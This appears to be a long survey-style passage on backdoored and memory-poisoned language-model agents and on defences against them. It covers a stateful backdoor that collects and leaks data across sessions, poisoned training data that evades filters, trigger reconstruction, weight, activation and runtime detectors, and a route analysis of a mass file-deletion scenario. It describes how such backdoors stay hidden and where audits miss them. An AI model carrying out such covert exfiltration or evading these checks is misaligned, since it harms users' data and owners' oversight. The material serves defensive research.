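In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor whose rule is stored in the model's weights. The attack needs several steps, and the conditions for them may never occur in the same session. For instance, one step might require access to files and another access to the network. A backdoor that kept no information between sessions could not complete the attack in that case.

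The team describes the attack as a state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them. Let $q$ be the state recorded in memory and $c$ the conditions in the current session, such as which tools are available. Together they determine the agent's behaviour $b$ and the next state $q'$:

$$
(q, c) \mapsto (q', b).
$$

In the main test, the trigger appears once, in the first session, and the agent records that the attack has begun. It waits for a session with access to certain information, saves it to memory, then waits for a session in which it can send the information out. If the tools it needs are missing, the agent does its normal work and leaves the saved attack state unchanged.

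The test ran over five sessions, and in two of them the agent only had to wait. The table shows the share of runs that had followed the plan correctly through the end of each session. Each figure is an average over three rounds of 100 runs.

| Model | 1: start | 2: wait | 3: collect | 4: wait | 5: send |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0% | 92.3% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.7% |
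| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 100% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 100% | 100% | 97.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% |

Mean completion was therefore 71.7% to 94.7%. Waiting caused few failures, and most occurred when the agent had to collect or send something. Without the trigger, the agents carried out some part of the attack in 0% to 7.3% of runs, but attempted the final step in at most 0.7%.

Dai and colleagues repeated the test with controlled tools in OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent harness. Both models they tried there completed the attack in 85% of runs. False activations were more common than in the original test, at 10% for the smaller model and 3% for the larger one, and could alert an owner to the backdoor.

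Another plan required the agent to check whether its saved information was out of date and, if so, collect it again. Over seven sessions, two models completed this plan in about 90% of runs, but Qwen2.5 7B did so in only 26%. A simpler plan, in which the agent waited until it had seen three conditions in any order, succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs.

These results show that small models can learn such a backdoor, but they come from a simplified environment. The harness loaded the whole memory at the start of every session, and another language model simulated many of the tools. A real memory system that summarised its entries or retrieved only some of them might lose the recorded state. The team did not test such a system or any defence.

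The email attack leaves an instruction in memory that a person could read and recognise as suspicious, while the stateful backdoor leaves a short record of its state and perhaps some copied information. A clean model would have no hidden rule for acting on that record.

### Cleaning up

If an agent has leaked data because of a memory backdoor, its owner cannot fix the agent by replacing the model. Even a model that is better at refusing to write false memories may not help, since Claude still acted on most of the false memories it retrieved in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues.

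If the owner wipes the memory instead, a stateful weight backdoor loses its progress but can start again the next time the trigger appears. An owner who does not know the cause has to deal with both the weights and the memory. The memory may also contain copies of sensitive information that the backdoor had yet to send, so the owner should not simply transfer it to the next system.

Configuration and extensions can hold hidden rules too. This table follows Matsuoka's recommendations for each part of the system.

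| Part | Action | What to use or do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | Replace | A fixed version known to be good. Also withdraw any models derived from the old one. |
| Memory | Rebuild | Records whose origin is known. Quarantine the old store. |
| Configuration, including startup instructions | Restore | A signed copy from a place the agent cannot change. |
| Extensions, such as plugins and skills | Rebuild | Fresh installations of listed versions. Also change every password and key the old ones could reach. |

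Matsuoka recommends starting recovery by revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic and stopping it from synchronising with other agents. These steps limit the damage even if nobody has found the backdoor yet. Investigators then preserve the logs and rebuild each part. They restore network access last and in stages, because a rebuilt agent that synchronises with a contaminated one could pick up the same rule again.

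Lin and colleagues point out that rebuilding memory is harder than deleting a bad entry, because one entry can leave traces in summaries, search indexes and shared stores. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the same point about learned skills, and recommends that anyone who claims to have repaired an agent state which derived records they repaired and which they could not reach.

Wiping the whole memory avoids this search but also deletes the user's useful memories. In *MemSecBench*, Chen and colleagues therefore tested selective repair by giving each poisoned agent a general request to clean up its memory. The agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but in only 56.1% did they also keep every good memory they were supposed to keep.

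This result varied widely between set-ups. With the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same memory system, A-MEM, repair succeeded in 93.3% of cases in OpenClaw but only 24.0% in the other harness, Hermes. A good result in one product is therefore weak evidence for a good result in another. Each set-up also ran each case only once, and another language model judged most of the outcomes, agreeing with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

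### Screening what goes into memory

Screening new entries for malicious content is a poor defence against false facts, because a plausible lie looks like any other note. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a screening system that caught 83% of ordinary indirect prompt injections but rejected none of 360 poisoned memories.

Another approach is to instruct the model not to save anything that an outside document asks it to save. Of the versions Pulipaka and colleagues tested, the best reduced the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved memories meant to change conversation from 95.0% to 6.2%. When the team adapted the attack to the new instructions, the rate rose to 64.6%. On Claude and Gemini it stayed at zero, so how well the defence works depends heavily on the model. The instructions had little effect on normal use, and all the models still saved memories when the user asked them to.

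Stricter defences treat information according to where it comes from, regardless of what it says. Das and colleagues tested four changes to their email assistant. The table shows the results for Gemini with retrieval from past conversations. Task success is the average over seven kinds of ordinary task, some needing only memory and others involving reading or sending email.

| Defence | ASR | Task success | Main cost |
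|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | – |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | The assistant forgets most of its own earlier suggestions |
| Save nothing after the agent reads email in a session | 5% | 71% | The assistant cannot recall facts from those sessions |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Some useful memories lose part of their meaning |
| Block sending after contact with untrusted content | 0% | 71% | The assistant cannot read an email and then reply to it |

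Gemini also had an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% with no memory, so the two results of 5% may just be background noise. The length limit is the weakest defence because a short instruction can still fit within it. With the explicit list, the limit left the ASR at 85% and still lowered task success from 74% to 59%.

How much usefulness an assistant loses depends on its job, which the averages don't show. Blocking outgoing email would take almost nothing from an assistant that answers questions about the user's past plans and never sends email, but it would remove most of the value of one whose main job is to answer email. Das and colleagues found that saving only the user's messages worked better for heavy email use, while an assistant that mainly recalls facts did better saving nothing from sessions in which it read email.

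### Recording where a memory came from

The block on sending data relies on provenance, a record of each memory's origin. The harness marks a session as untrusted once the agent reads the inbox. It also marks anything the agent saves afterwards, and a later session that retrieves a marked memory becomes untrusted too. The harness blocks every attempt to send data from an untrusted session.

A planted instruction from an email always carries the mark, so the agent cannot send anything after retrieving it. Das and colleagues could prove this mathematically because it holds whatever the model does. The proof assumes that the harness never loses a mark, and it covers only the blocked tools. A false memory could still distort the assistant's advice, because giving advice does not require a blocked tool.

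The marks may also spread over time, though the tests did not measure this. If a session retrieves one marked memory, everything it saves afterwards is also marked, including facts that the user supplied. After months of use, a large share of the memory could be untrusted, and the agent could rarely send anything without the user's help.

Summarizing can also hide where a memory came from. If a model summarizes an email as "the user prefers this account", the summary no longer shows that the information came from an outsider. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this by basing a memory's authority on records that the platform keeps, not on the summary's wording.

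A milder use of provenance is to let the agent retrieve untrusted memories but rank them below trusted ones. According to *Utility Under Attack*, this can amount to a ban, because an untrusted memory may never reach the agent if a moderately similar trusted one exists. The user would then lose useful facts from emails and documents without knowing it.

### Rolling memory back

Rollback returns the memory to an earlier saved state. The owner has to know roughly when the poisoning happened, and loses whatever the agent has learned since then. Provenance records can reduce this loss by letting the owner remove only the entries that came from the bad source and anything derived from them.

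*memorywire* (2026) proposes a common format for agent memory and includes a test of such repairs. The test plants 30 malicious entries and scores each repair from 0 to 1, giving a high score only if the repair removes the bad entries, keeps the useful ones and prevents the bad ones from coming back. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. Tracking each entry's provenance worked best, but the format's developers also designed the test, so independent results would be more convincing.

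Few systems offer rollback. *Always-On Agents*, a survey from June 2026, found it in only 27 of 435 works on agent memory, and none of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded or how much time or money it took. *MemSecBench*, published a month later, measured success but not time or money.

None of these memory defences removes a weight backdoor, but some could interrupt one that saves its progress in memory. If the trigger arrived in an email, for example, a harness with provenance marks would label the recorded state as untrusted and later refuse to send the collected data. But nothing would be marked if the trigger was in the user's own request, as in the tests by Dai and colleagues, and the data came from the user's files. The harness would therefore also have to track sensitive information from one session to the next and restrict where the agent can send it. Dai and colleagues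 suggest auditing data flow across sessions in this way, but nobody has yet measured how well it would work against their backdoor or how much it would hinder ordinary tasks.

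## What audits of one stage detect and miss

Recovering from a backdoor is slow and uncertain, so owners want to find it before it activates. Most detection methods are single-stage audits, which check only one of the training data, the finished model or the running system. Each audit has a detection rate, the share of bad items (documents, models or single requests) it flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of clean items it flags. The share of alarms that are real depends on both rates and on how common bad items are.

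### Checking the training data

A data auditor looks for poisoned samples before training begins. Some filters flag documents that use certain words much more often than a reference collection does. Others use a language model to judge each document, or convert the documents into lists of numbers and look for outliers.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, 250 of them poisoned. A filter catches 90% of poisoned documents and has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

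| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Clean documents | about 49,990 | about 949,760 | 999,750 |

The share of flagged documents that are poisoned is

$$
\frac{225}{225 + 49{,}990} \approx 0.45\%,
$$

or about one in 223. A person who spent a minute on each flagged document would need nearly 840 hours to check them all. The total number of alarms would not even show whether an attack had taken place. A completely clean corpus would produce about 50,000 alarms, only about 210 fewer, and chance alone typically changes the total by about that much.

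The developer could skip the review and discard everything the filter flags. This would remove 5% of the clean data and leave 25 poisoned documents. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, so 25 would probably fail too. A developer can therefore stop an attack with a mediocre filter without identifying the attack. But an attacker who expected the filter could submit 2,500 documents, and about 250 would get through.

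The filter's flags are more often correct on fine-tuning data, where poisoned samples make up a larger share. In a set of 4,000 agent traces with 200 poisoned ones, the same filter would flag 180 poisoned and 190 clean traces, so nearly half of the flagged traces would be poisoned. It would miss the other 20 poisoned traces.

Real filters did much worse on agent traces of this kind. Boisvert and colleagues tested data screening and several defences for later stages, and concluded that the defences either failed to reduce attack success or raised too many false alarms to be practical. One difficulty is that the harmful step looks ordinary out of context. Agents routinely send data to logging services and customer databases, so a filter can't treat every outgoing call as an attack. It would have to check whether each call, and the data it sends, fits the task.

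### Poisoned data that looks ordinary

A filter can also fail because no single sample looks wrong. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes models that developed a liking for a chosen target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) after training on short, ordinary answers to everyday requests. In the main experiments this preference had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor, but the team also made a version with a trigger.

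To check that their filters were reasonable, the team first tried them on other attacks. A word-frequency filter and a judge model each caught every poisoned sample in a standard backdoor dataset that used an odd word as the trigger, with false-alarm rates of 0% and 6% respectively. In another test, a judge model given the attacker's code removed all 1,035 samples with hidden messages and none of the 1,035 ordinary ones.

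The same kinds of filter caught less than 6% of the *Phantom Transfer* samples. The word-frequency filters flagged 4.1% to 5.4%, depending on the target, and the judges flagged 0.1% to 5.8%. On clean data, the basic word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% and the basic judge 7.8%. The filters therefore flagged poisoned samples at little more than their usual false-alarm rates, even when the judge was told the target and how the attack worked.

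The team then trained models on the data that remained after each defence and asked them 50 variants of "name your favourite" in the relevant category. This table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the attacker's target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | Random 10% removed | Judge that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
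| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues report that the attack survived 11 defences, although one of these appears to be the random-removal control in the first column. They call the reductions from the strongest defences marginal, which is true of the judge in most cases. But paraphrasing cut the figure for Reagan by more than two thirds, and the classifier stopped the attack for Stalin. No defence stopped it for all four targets. A real defender also wouldn't have labelled samples of the poison to train a classifier on.

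Data this hard to filter has a drawback for the attacker. Most of the datasets were poisoned throughout, and success depended on the share of poisoned samples rather than their number. In one test, 2,000 poisoned samples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. An outsider who slipped 250 such samples into a million documents would probably achieve nothing. The attack is better suited to a supplier who provides a large part of a fine-tuning dataset.

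The version with a trigger used 50,000 samples, half of them poisoned. The trained models mentioned Catholicism more often when a question about religion also mentioned Reagan. This link persisted after paraphrasing and after filtering by a judge informed of the attack. The trigger was not very precise, because mentioning the United States also increased the effect somewhat. The samples looked harmless to the team, but nobody has formally tested whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

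Even a perfect training data filter would miss a backdoor that an attacker adds by editing the model's parameters, and a company that downloads a finished model often can't see the training data.

### Testing the model's behaviour

The simplest audit of a finished model is to give it many inputs and look for bad outputs. This requires no access to the parameters and can find frequent faults, but it is a poor way to find a backdoor with a rare trigger.

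Suppose that one prompt in a million contains the trigger. The chance that 10,000 random tests include it at least once is

$$
1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%.
$$

A tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. The target behaviour would also have to appear in that test, and the tester would have to recognise it as wrong.

If 10,000 random tests produce no incident, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three prompts in 10,000 set off the behaviour. For a service with 10 million requests a day, that still allows up to 3,000 incidents a day. The result also covers only accidental activation, not deliberate activation by an attacker who knows the trigger.

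Auditors can improve their chances by choosing tests deliberately rather than at random. Draganov and colleagues tried three such methods. They asked models directly about their preferences, gave them the start of a sentence whose completion could be revealing, and ran Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the model being audited and another judges the conversation.

Direct questioning worked well on the models whose preference had no trigger. A judge model returned the verdict "something is off" in 100% of these tests, against 30% for a clean model. The 30% is a high false-alarm rate, but an auditor with a clean model for comparison could still use the gap. Sentence completion gave mixed results, and Petri's scores hardly differed between poisoned and clean models.

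For the models with a trigger, direct questioning and sentence completion both did much worse, and Petri again showed little difference. A model that always likes Reagan reveals this whenever someone asks about favourite politicians, but one that favours Catholicism only when Reagan comes up answers most questions about religion normally. To detect this, the auditor would have to combine the two subjects without knowing that they are connected.

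### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, replaces random testing with a search. For an image classifier, the auditor looks for a small patch that makes clean images of every kind come out as one particular class. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, write the search for a class $c$ as

$$
\min_{m,\,p}\; \text{average of } L\big(f(x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m),\, c\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 .
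$$

The mask $m$ marks which pixels of the image $x$ to replace, and the pattern $p$ supplies the new ones. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The loss $L$ is small when the network $f$ outputs class $c$, and the last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large masks. If most classes need a patch that covers half the image but one needs only a few pixels, that class is probably the target of a backdoor.

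The search can fail when the trigger is not a patch. For example, a slight warping of the whole image leaves no small set of pixels to recover. In tests by Arazzi and Nocera, an early reconstruction method called Neural Cleanse identified the correct target class for only 35.1% of backdoored networks and was especially weak on warping triggers. A newer method, K-Arm, identified the correct class for 79.6%. The search may also find a trigger that the attacker never planted, or just an adversarial example.

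Reese and colleagues compared many detection methods in TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that built thousands of test models. TrojAI assumed that the auditor receives a finished model and has no control over its training, as when a company downloads a model. The programme left out methods that look for poisoned samples in training data.

Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger, but it takes a lot of computing. The main alternative was to look for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. This is fast, and it worked best on small models when the auditor had a reference set of other models. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

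Detectors for one kind of model often failed on another, and adapting a method from images to language took a lot of extra work. The programme also found what it calls natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from clean data. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Detecting these shortcuts is useful because attackers can exploit them, but their presence doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

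Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models, partly because there are too many possible texts to search. They also found no reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. TrojAI's results therefore support auditing small models of a familiar type, but they give much less reason to trust an audit that finds no backdoor in a modern chatbot.

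### Inspecting the weights

Arazzi and Nocera developed a way to find a backdoor's target class from a model's weights. The auditor needs the model and a small set of clean images, but not the trigger or any poisoned images. For each class, the auditor trains a small adapter that pushes the model towards that class, then measures how the adapter changes the weights.

The idea is that a backdoor has already given the network a shortcut to its target class. Pushing the network further in that direction should therefore take only a small change, and the change should line up well with the existing weights. If $W$ is the original weight matrix and $\Delta W_c$ the change for class $c$, the size and alignment of the change are

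$$
E_c = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_c \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert}, \qquad
C_c = \frac{\langle W, \Delta W_c \rangle}{\lVert W \rVert\, \lVert \Delta W_c \rVert}.
$$

The auditor scores each class's alignment and size by how far they are from those of a typical class, then subtracts the size score from the alignment score. A class with an alignment score of 2.5 and a size score of −2 gets 4.5, while a typical class gets about 0. The auditor suspects the class with the highest result.

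When 20% of a network's training images were poisoned, this method identified the right class 86.7% of the time and ranked it in the top three 94.3% of the time. The best competing method, MM-BD, scored 80.0% and 91.1%. MM-BD needs no clean images, so it would be the better choice for an auditor who has none.

These figures cover only backdoored networks, but an auditor must first decide whether a network has a backdoor. The method trains two adapters for each class, one on clean images and one on images generated from the network, and raises a confident alarm if both kinds of adapter point to the same class. It raised false alarms of this kind on 25% of 48 clean networks. The rate was 41.7% for datasets with ten classes and 8.3% for those with more, probably because two wrong guesses are less likely to agree when there are more classes.

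On backdoored networks, the two adapters identified the same class about 70% of the time, and that class was nearly always the right one. At these rates, an auditor who checked 1,000 downloaded models, 10 of them backdoored, would flag about 7 of the 10 and nearly 250 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 3% of the alarms would be real. Acting on a false alarm does limited damage, though. When Arazzi and Nocera repaired clean networks that their method had flagged, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points on average and by no more than 4.7.

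The method also depends on a strong backdoor. The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, when the auditor named more classes in uncertain cases.

| Poisoning rate | Average number of classes named | Target class among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.08 | 42% |
| 5% | 2.29 | 79% |
| 10% | 2.54 | 83% |
| 20% | 1.83 | 96% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the method does little better than guessing, since picking three of the ten classes at random would include the target about 30% of the time. Attackers don't need a high rate, as the *Lilith* attack on image classifiers worked at 0.5%.

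Narcissus, a clean-label attack that leaves all labels correct, prevented identification of the target class even when the backdoor worked almost every time. On three of four networks trained on CIFAR-10, neither adapter identified the right class. Arazzi and Nocera found that the other target-identification methods also failed on this attack.

Backdoors in agents are harder to detect. Boisvert and colleagues also tested a detector that examines the weights of backdoored base models, and it missed the malicious behaviour. As with data screening, this is evidence only against the detector they tested, not against weight inspection in general.

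### Reading the model's activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input. An auditor who can read them may detect an active backdoor even if the output looks normal, but some methods need examples of the trigger first.

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, designed such a method for a small network that separates harmless from malicious internet traffic. For any single input, a network of this type behaves like a simple linear formula. The auditor can therefore calculate how much each feature adds to the answer by multiplying its value by its slope:

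$$
\phi_{ij} = \beta_{ij}\, x_{ij}.
$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in traffic record $i$, and $\beta_{ij}$ is its slope for that record. The auditor groups records with similar contributions and compares each group with the largest one. In a small group, one field might account for almost all of the "harmless" verdict even though it hardly matters elsewhere. An expert then examines those records to decide whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary quirk of the data.

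The method produces an explanation that a person can check, and it can guide a repair that cuts only the connections the trigger uses. But it needs data that already contains the trigger. In the team's experiments, a trigger in 1% of the samples was enough. A developer who still has the poisoned training set has this data, but a company that downloaded only the model has no triggered records to group.

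In *MECHAUDIT-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 40 attacks on five open language models with 3 billion to 20 billion parameters, looking for signs that several kinds of attack might share. Five of the attacks were backdoors in the model's parameters, and the others included prompt injection, poisoned memory and requests worded to get around a refusal.

The detector records the activations at the last token of the prompt in every layer. One part compares these activations with those from known attacks, and another measures how far they are from those of harmless requests. The detector raises an alarm if either score is above its threshold. Each threshold is meant to flag at most 0.5% of harmless requests, for a total of at most 1%.

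The test for unfamiliar attacks left one attack out of the training data at a time and then measured how often the detector caught it. The average detection rate was 81.1%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.70%. When a whole category was left out, the detection rate was still 78.1%. A simpler detector based on short word and character sequences had a higher average, 92.7%, but missed one attack completely. Consistency can matter more to a defender than the average, because an attacker can choose whichever attack the detector misses.

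On average across the five models, the new detector found at least half the cases of every attack, but its detection rate varied widely among the backdoors.

| Backdoor | Average detection rate | Lowest on any model | Highest on any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection | 50.4% | 12.5% | 76.8% |
| Universal jailbreak backdoor | 53.9% | 4.5% | 97.3% |
| Instructions as backdoors | 67.5% | 0% | 99.1% |
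| BadEdit | 79.8% | 22.6% | 100% |
| BadAgent | 70.7% | 63.4% | 81.2% |

The 0% detection rate is for a backdoor in Qwen3-4B with an instruction as its trigger. The backdoor had an attack success rate of 87%, and the model's accuracy without the trigger was still above 96%, so it was the kind of backdoor an attacker would want.

An alarm from this detector doesn't mean that an attack succeeded. BadEdit, for example, worked in less than 1% of cases on these models, yet the detector flagged most of its inputs. Guo and colleagues also tried to predict success from the activations, but their results were close to chance. An alarm also doesn't show that someone has tampered with the model file, since a clean model would trigger one when given an unusual malicious prompt.

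The detector also needs a set of harmless requests for each model it protects. When the team moved it to a new model without this calibration, and also left out the attack's category, the detection rate fell to 5%. They did not test attackers who know about the detector and try to avoid it.

### Watching the running system

A runtime audit checks each request or action as it happens. The auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the attacker supplies it, but the audit must be fast enough to stop the action.

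Many products use a guardrail, a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models on their backdoored agents, and none detected or prevented the data leaks. The difficulty is the same as in data screening. When a permitted tool call contains customer data, a guardrail may have no way to detect that the user never asked for the call.

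Checking only that the agent completes its task doesn't help either, because the agents Feng and colleagues tested often completed their tasks while carrying out the attack.

*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses the internal state of agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. The backdoors are in the model's weights, and the trigger is something on the screen. The auditor needs the weights and several hundred clean steps, but no examples of an attack.

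The method relies on a difference in what controls the agent. Normally, changing the instruction changes the click. If a trigger has taken over, the instruction may have less influence than usual, or one part of the screen may have more. The audit runs in three steps:

1. A quick check compares the agent's internal state with those of clean steps. About 5% of clean steps and at least 98% of triggered ones look unusual enough to go further.
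2. The audit replaces the instruction with up to four others, such as a request to click a different button, and measures how much the internal state changes. It also blurs up to four parts of the screen, one at a time, and measures the same thing.
3. It compares both effects with those for clean steps that look similarly unusual, and combines them into one score.

Let $u$ be how much stronger than normal the effect of the screen region is, and $v$ how much weaker than normal the effect of the instruction is. The score is

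$$
\rho = \sqrt{\max(u, 0)^2 + \max(v, 0)^2}.
$$

In one triggered step, $u$ was 1.35 and $v$ was 3.63, giving a score of about 3.9. Negative values count as zero, so a normal result on one measure can't cancel a suspicious result on the other. If the score is above a threshold, the harness stops the action and shows a person the suspicious part of the screen.

The team trained a 3-billion-parameter agent with each of five backdoors. The table shows the detection rate at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, counting only the steps in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The simple check uses only the distance from clean internal states, as in the first step above. Its threshold is stricter than in that step.

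| Trigger and target behaviour | Simple check | IDEA |
|---|---|---|
| Icon in a corner, click a fixed place | 99.9% | 100% |
| Pop-up banner, click the banner | 99.9% | 100% |
| Icon in a corner, type the attacker's text | 100% | 99.9% |
| Icon at a random place, click the icon | 53.2% | 96.2% |
| Faint pattern over the whole screen | 89.1% | 89.8% |

The measured false-alarm rate was 0.6% to 0.8%. The simple check did about as well as the full method on four of the five backdoors, so most of the full method's advantage comes from the fifth, whose trigger is an icon that moves around. A backdoored agent can be as confident in a wrong click as in a right one. Detectors that used only the model's output probabilities, such as how unsure it was of its next token, caught less than 2% of cases for every trigger.

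Kou and colleagues chose their scoring formula after seeing earlier results for these five backdoors, so its results on them may overstate how well it works. They then tested it on two new agents. It detected 97.5% of cases in the one with an unfamiliar full-screen pattern, and 88.3% in the other, which used the moving icon in a different model with 7 billion parameters. For each agent, some other method did better, but none of the alternatives did well on both.

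The delay is small. An ordinary step takes 0.65 seconds, and the quick check adds 0.034. The full audit takes another 0.79 seconds, but in the timed tests only about 3% of clean steps needed it. The average cost for a clean step is therefore

$$
0.034 + 0.03 \times 0.79 \approx 0.06 \text{ seconds},
$$

or about 9%. Nearly every triggered step gets the full audit and takes roughly twice as long as usual, which hardly matters if the audit then stops an attack.

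False alarms could be a bigger nuisance. At a rate of 0.7% per step, a 50-step task has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, if they occur independently. That might be acceptable when someone is available to check each alarm, but an agent working overnight could wait hours for a person to respond. A stricter false-alarm target of 0.5% lowered the average detection rate from 97.2% to 84.4%, and the rate for the full-screen pattern to 56.9%.

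A low number of alarms also doesn't show that the agent is clean, because a runtime audit can detect a backdoor only when the trigger is present. Kou and colleagues exclude poisoned memory and retrieval, in which the harmful rule is in stored text and the weights may be clean. Memory defences that track where information came from cover part of this gap, but they would not detect an icon that activates a rule in the weights.

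## Following a backdoor across all stages compared with auditing one

An owner who audits both the model's weights and the running system still does not know whether a complete attack could exploit the gaps between the two audits. In lifecycle analysis, the analyst instead starts from the attack, lists the conditions it needs, maps every route that connects them, and looks for controls that block all the routes. A set of conditions whose removal blocks every route is called a cut set.

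For example, a thief can steal a painting from a house only if the painting is there and either the door or the window is unlocked. Moving the painting elsewhere stops the theft. If the painting stays, the owner has to lock both the door and the window, because even an excellent lock on the door achieves little while the window is unlocked.

### Six conditions and three routes

Matsuoka applies this method to a worst case called "Order 66", in which many agents carry the same dormant rule to delete every file they can reach, and a later message activates it. The name comes from a command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its own commanders. The attack requires six conditions.

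| Condition | Meaning | How an owner could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Implant ($I$) | A hidden rule is present in the weights, memory or harness | Find the rule and delete it |
| Dormancy ($D$) | The rule survives until the attacker needs it | Rebuild or replace whatever holds it in time |
| Trigger ($T$) | Something the agent reads activates the rule | Keep the trigger away from the agent |
| Authority ($A$) | The harness lets the agent carry out the harmful action | Refuse the action in software outside the model |
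| Reachable target ($W$) | The action can affect something valuable | Make important files read-only |
| Failed recovery ($U$) | The owner cannot contain or repair the damage in time | Keep backups that no agent can change |

With $\wedge$ for "and", the common core of the attack is

$$
C = I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U.
$$

To cause damage on a large scale, the attack must also reach many systems. A compromised release does this when a popular model, adapter or plugin already contains the rule and a widely sent message later triggers it. With later seeding, the agents start out clean and pick up the rule from something like a shared memory before the message arrives. The attack can also spread between agents, with each infected agent passing the rule or the triggering message to others. In slightly changed notation, the routes are

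$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_{\text{release}} &= C \wedge R_I \wedge R_T \\
Q_{\text{seeding}} &= C \wedge R_S \wedge R_T \\
Q_{\text{spread}} &= C \wedge R_P .
\end{aligned}
$$

$R_I$ means that a release carries the rule to enough systems, and $R_S$ means that later seeding does so. $R_T$ means that the trigger reaches enough of those systems, and $R_P$ means that agents pass the attack on widely enough. The attack succeeds if any one of the three routes is complete. The last route has no separate term for delivering the trigger because the message passed between agents can carry it.

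### Controls that block every route

All three routes contain $C$, so removing any one of its six conditions stops them all. An owner who cannot guarantee removing at least one has to block the routes at the points where they differ.

| What the owner blocks | Compromised release | Later seeding | Spread between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release only | Blocked | Open | Open |
| Trigger delivery only | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
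| Spread between agents only | Open | Open | Blocked |
| Release and seeding | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Trigger delivery and spread | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Release, seeding and spread | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Any such set has to include spread between agents, because the third route depends on nothing else outside the core. The other two routes both need trigger delivery, so blocking it stops both. An owner who cannot block trigger delivery has to block release and seeding separately. Dropping any item from the set in either of the last two rows reopens a route.

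The conditions differ in how reliably an owner can remove them. To remove the implant, its dormancy or the trigger, the owner must know something about a rule that the attacker has hidden. Authority, targets and recovery are ordinary security matters. Software outside the model can refuse a deletion without knowing why the agent requested it. Matsuoka adds that such a check works only if every action passes through it. A list of permissions in the agent's own instructions is not an outside check, because a compromised model may ignore it.

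Removing failed recovery also has a narrower effect than removing any of the other five. Good backups keep the first deletion from becoming a lasting loss across many systems, but they do not prevent the deletion itself.

The logic is sound, but it depends on the analyst's list of routes, so a control can be less effective in practice than the analysis suggests. For example, filtering email and documents would not block a date trigger, because every agent that knows the date receives the trigger. The owner would have to hide the date from the agents or use the set of three.

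### What a clean model scan leaves open

Suppose a company scans its model's weights and correctly finds no backdoor, which assumes a better scan than any in the published tests. The value of that result still depends on the system around the model.

A chat-only model on a local computer has no tools, credentials, network access or lasting memory. Even a backdoored model would have no authority to delete anything in this setup, so none of the three routes can be completed. A backdoor could still make it produce misleading text, which a user might act on. The clean scan rules out the main place where such a rule could be hidden, but files supplied with the weights could still contain one.

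When a group of agents share memory, message each other and install the same plugins, scanning a model's weights can rule out only a backdoor in those weights. A plugin can still bring in the backdoor rule, and a clean model can read a poisoned page and save the rule to shared memory, where other agents retrieve it. The scan is therefore less informative about networked agents than about a model running alone, even though the networked agents could do more damage.

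Matsuoka compares four designs in this way.

| System | Main controls outside the model | Open routes to large-scale damage | Worst remaining outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-only model | No tools, credentials, network or lasting memory | None | Misleading text |
| Isolated agent with tools | Disposable workspace, fixed startup settings, no messaging, saved snapshots | None | Damage inside the workspace |
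| Networked group with shared memory | Few | All three | Damage across the group, and reinfection after repairs |
| Hardened networked group | Signed releases, checked memory writes, filtered messages, few permissions, protected backups | None | One agent misbehaves |

These entries come from reasoning about the designs, not from attacks on real systems. The hardened group has at least two controls on each route, so a route stays closed if one control fails.

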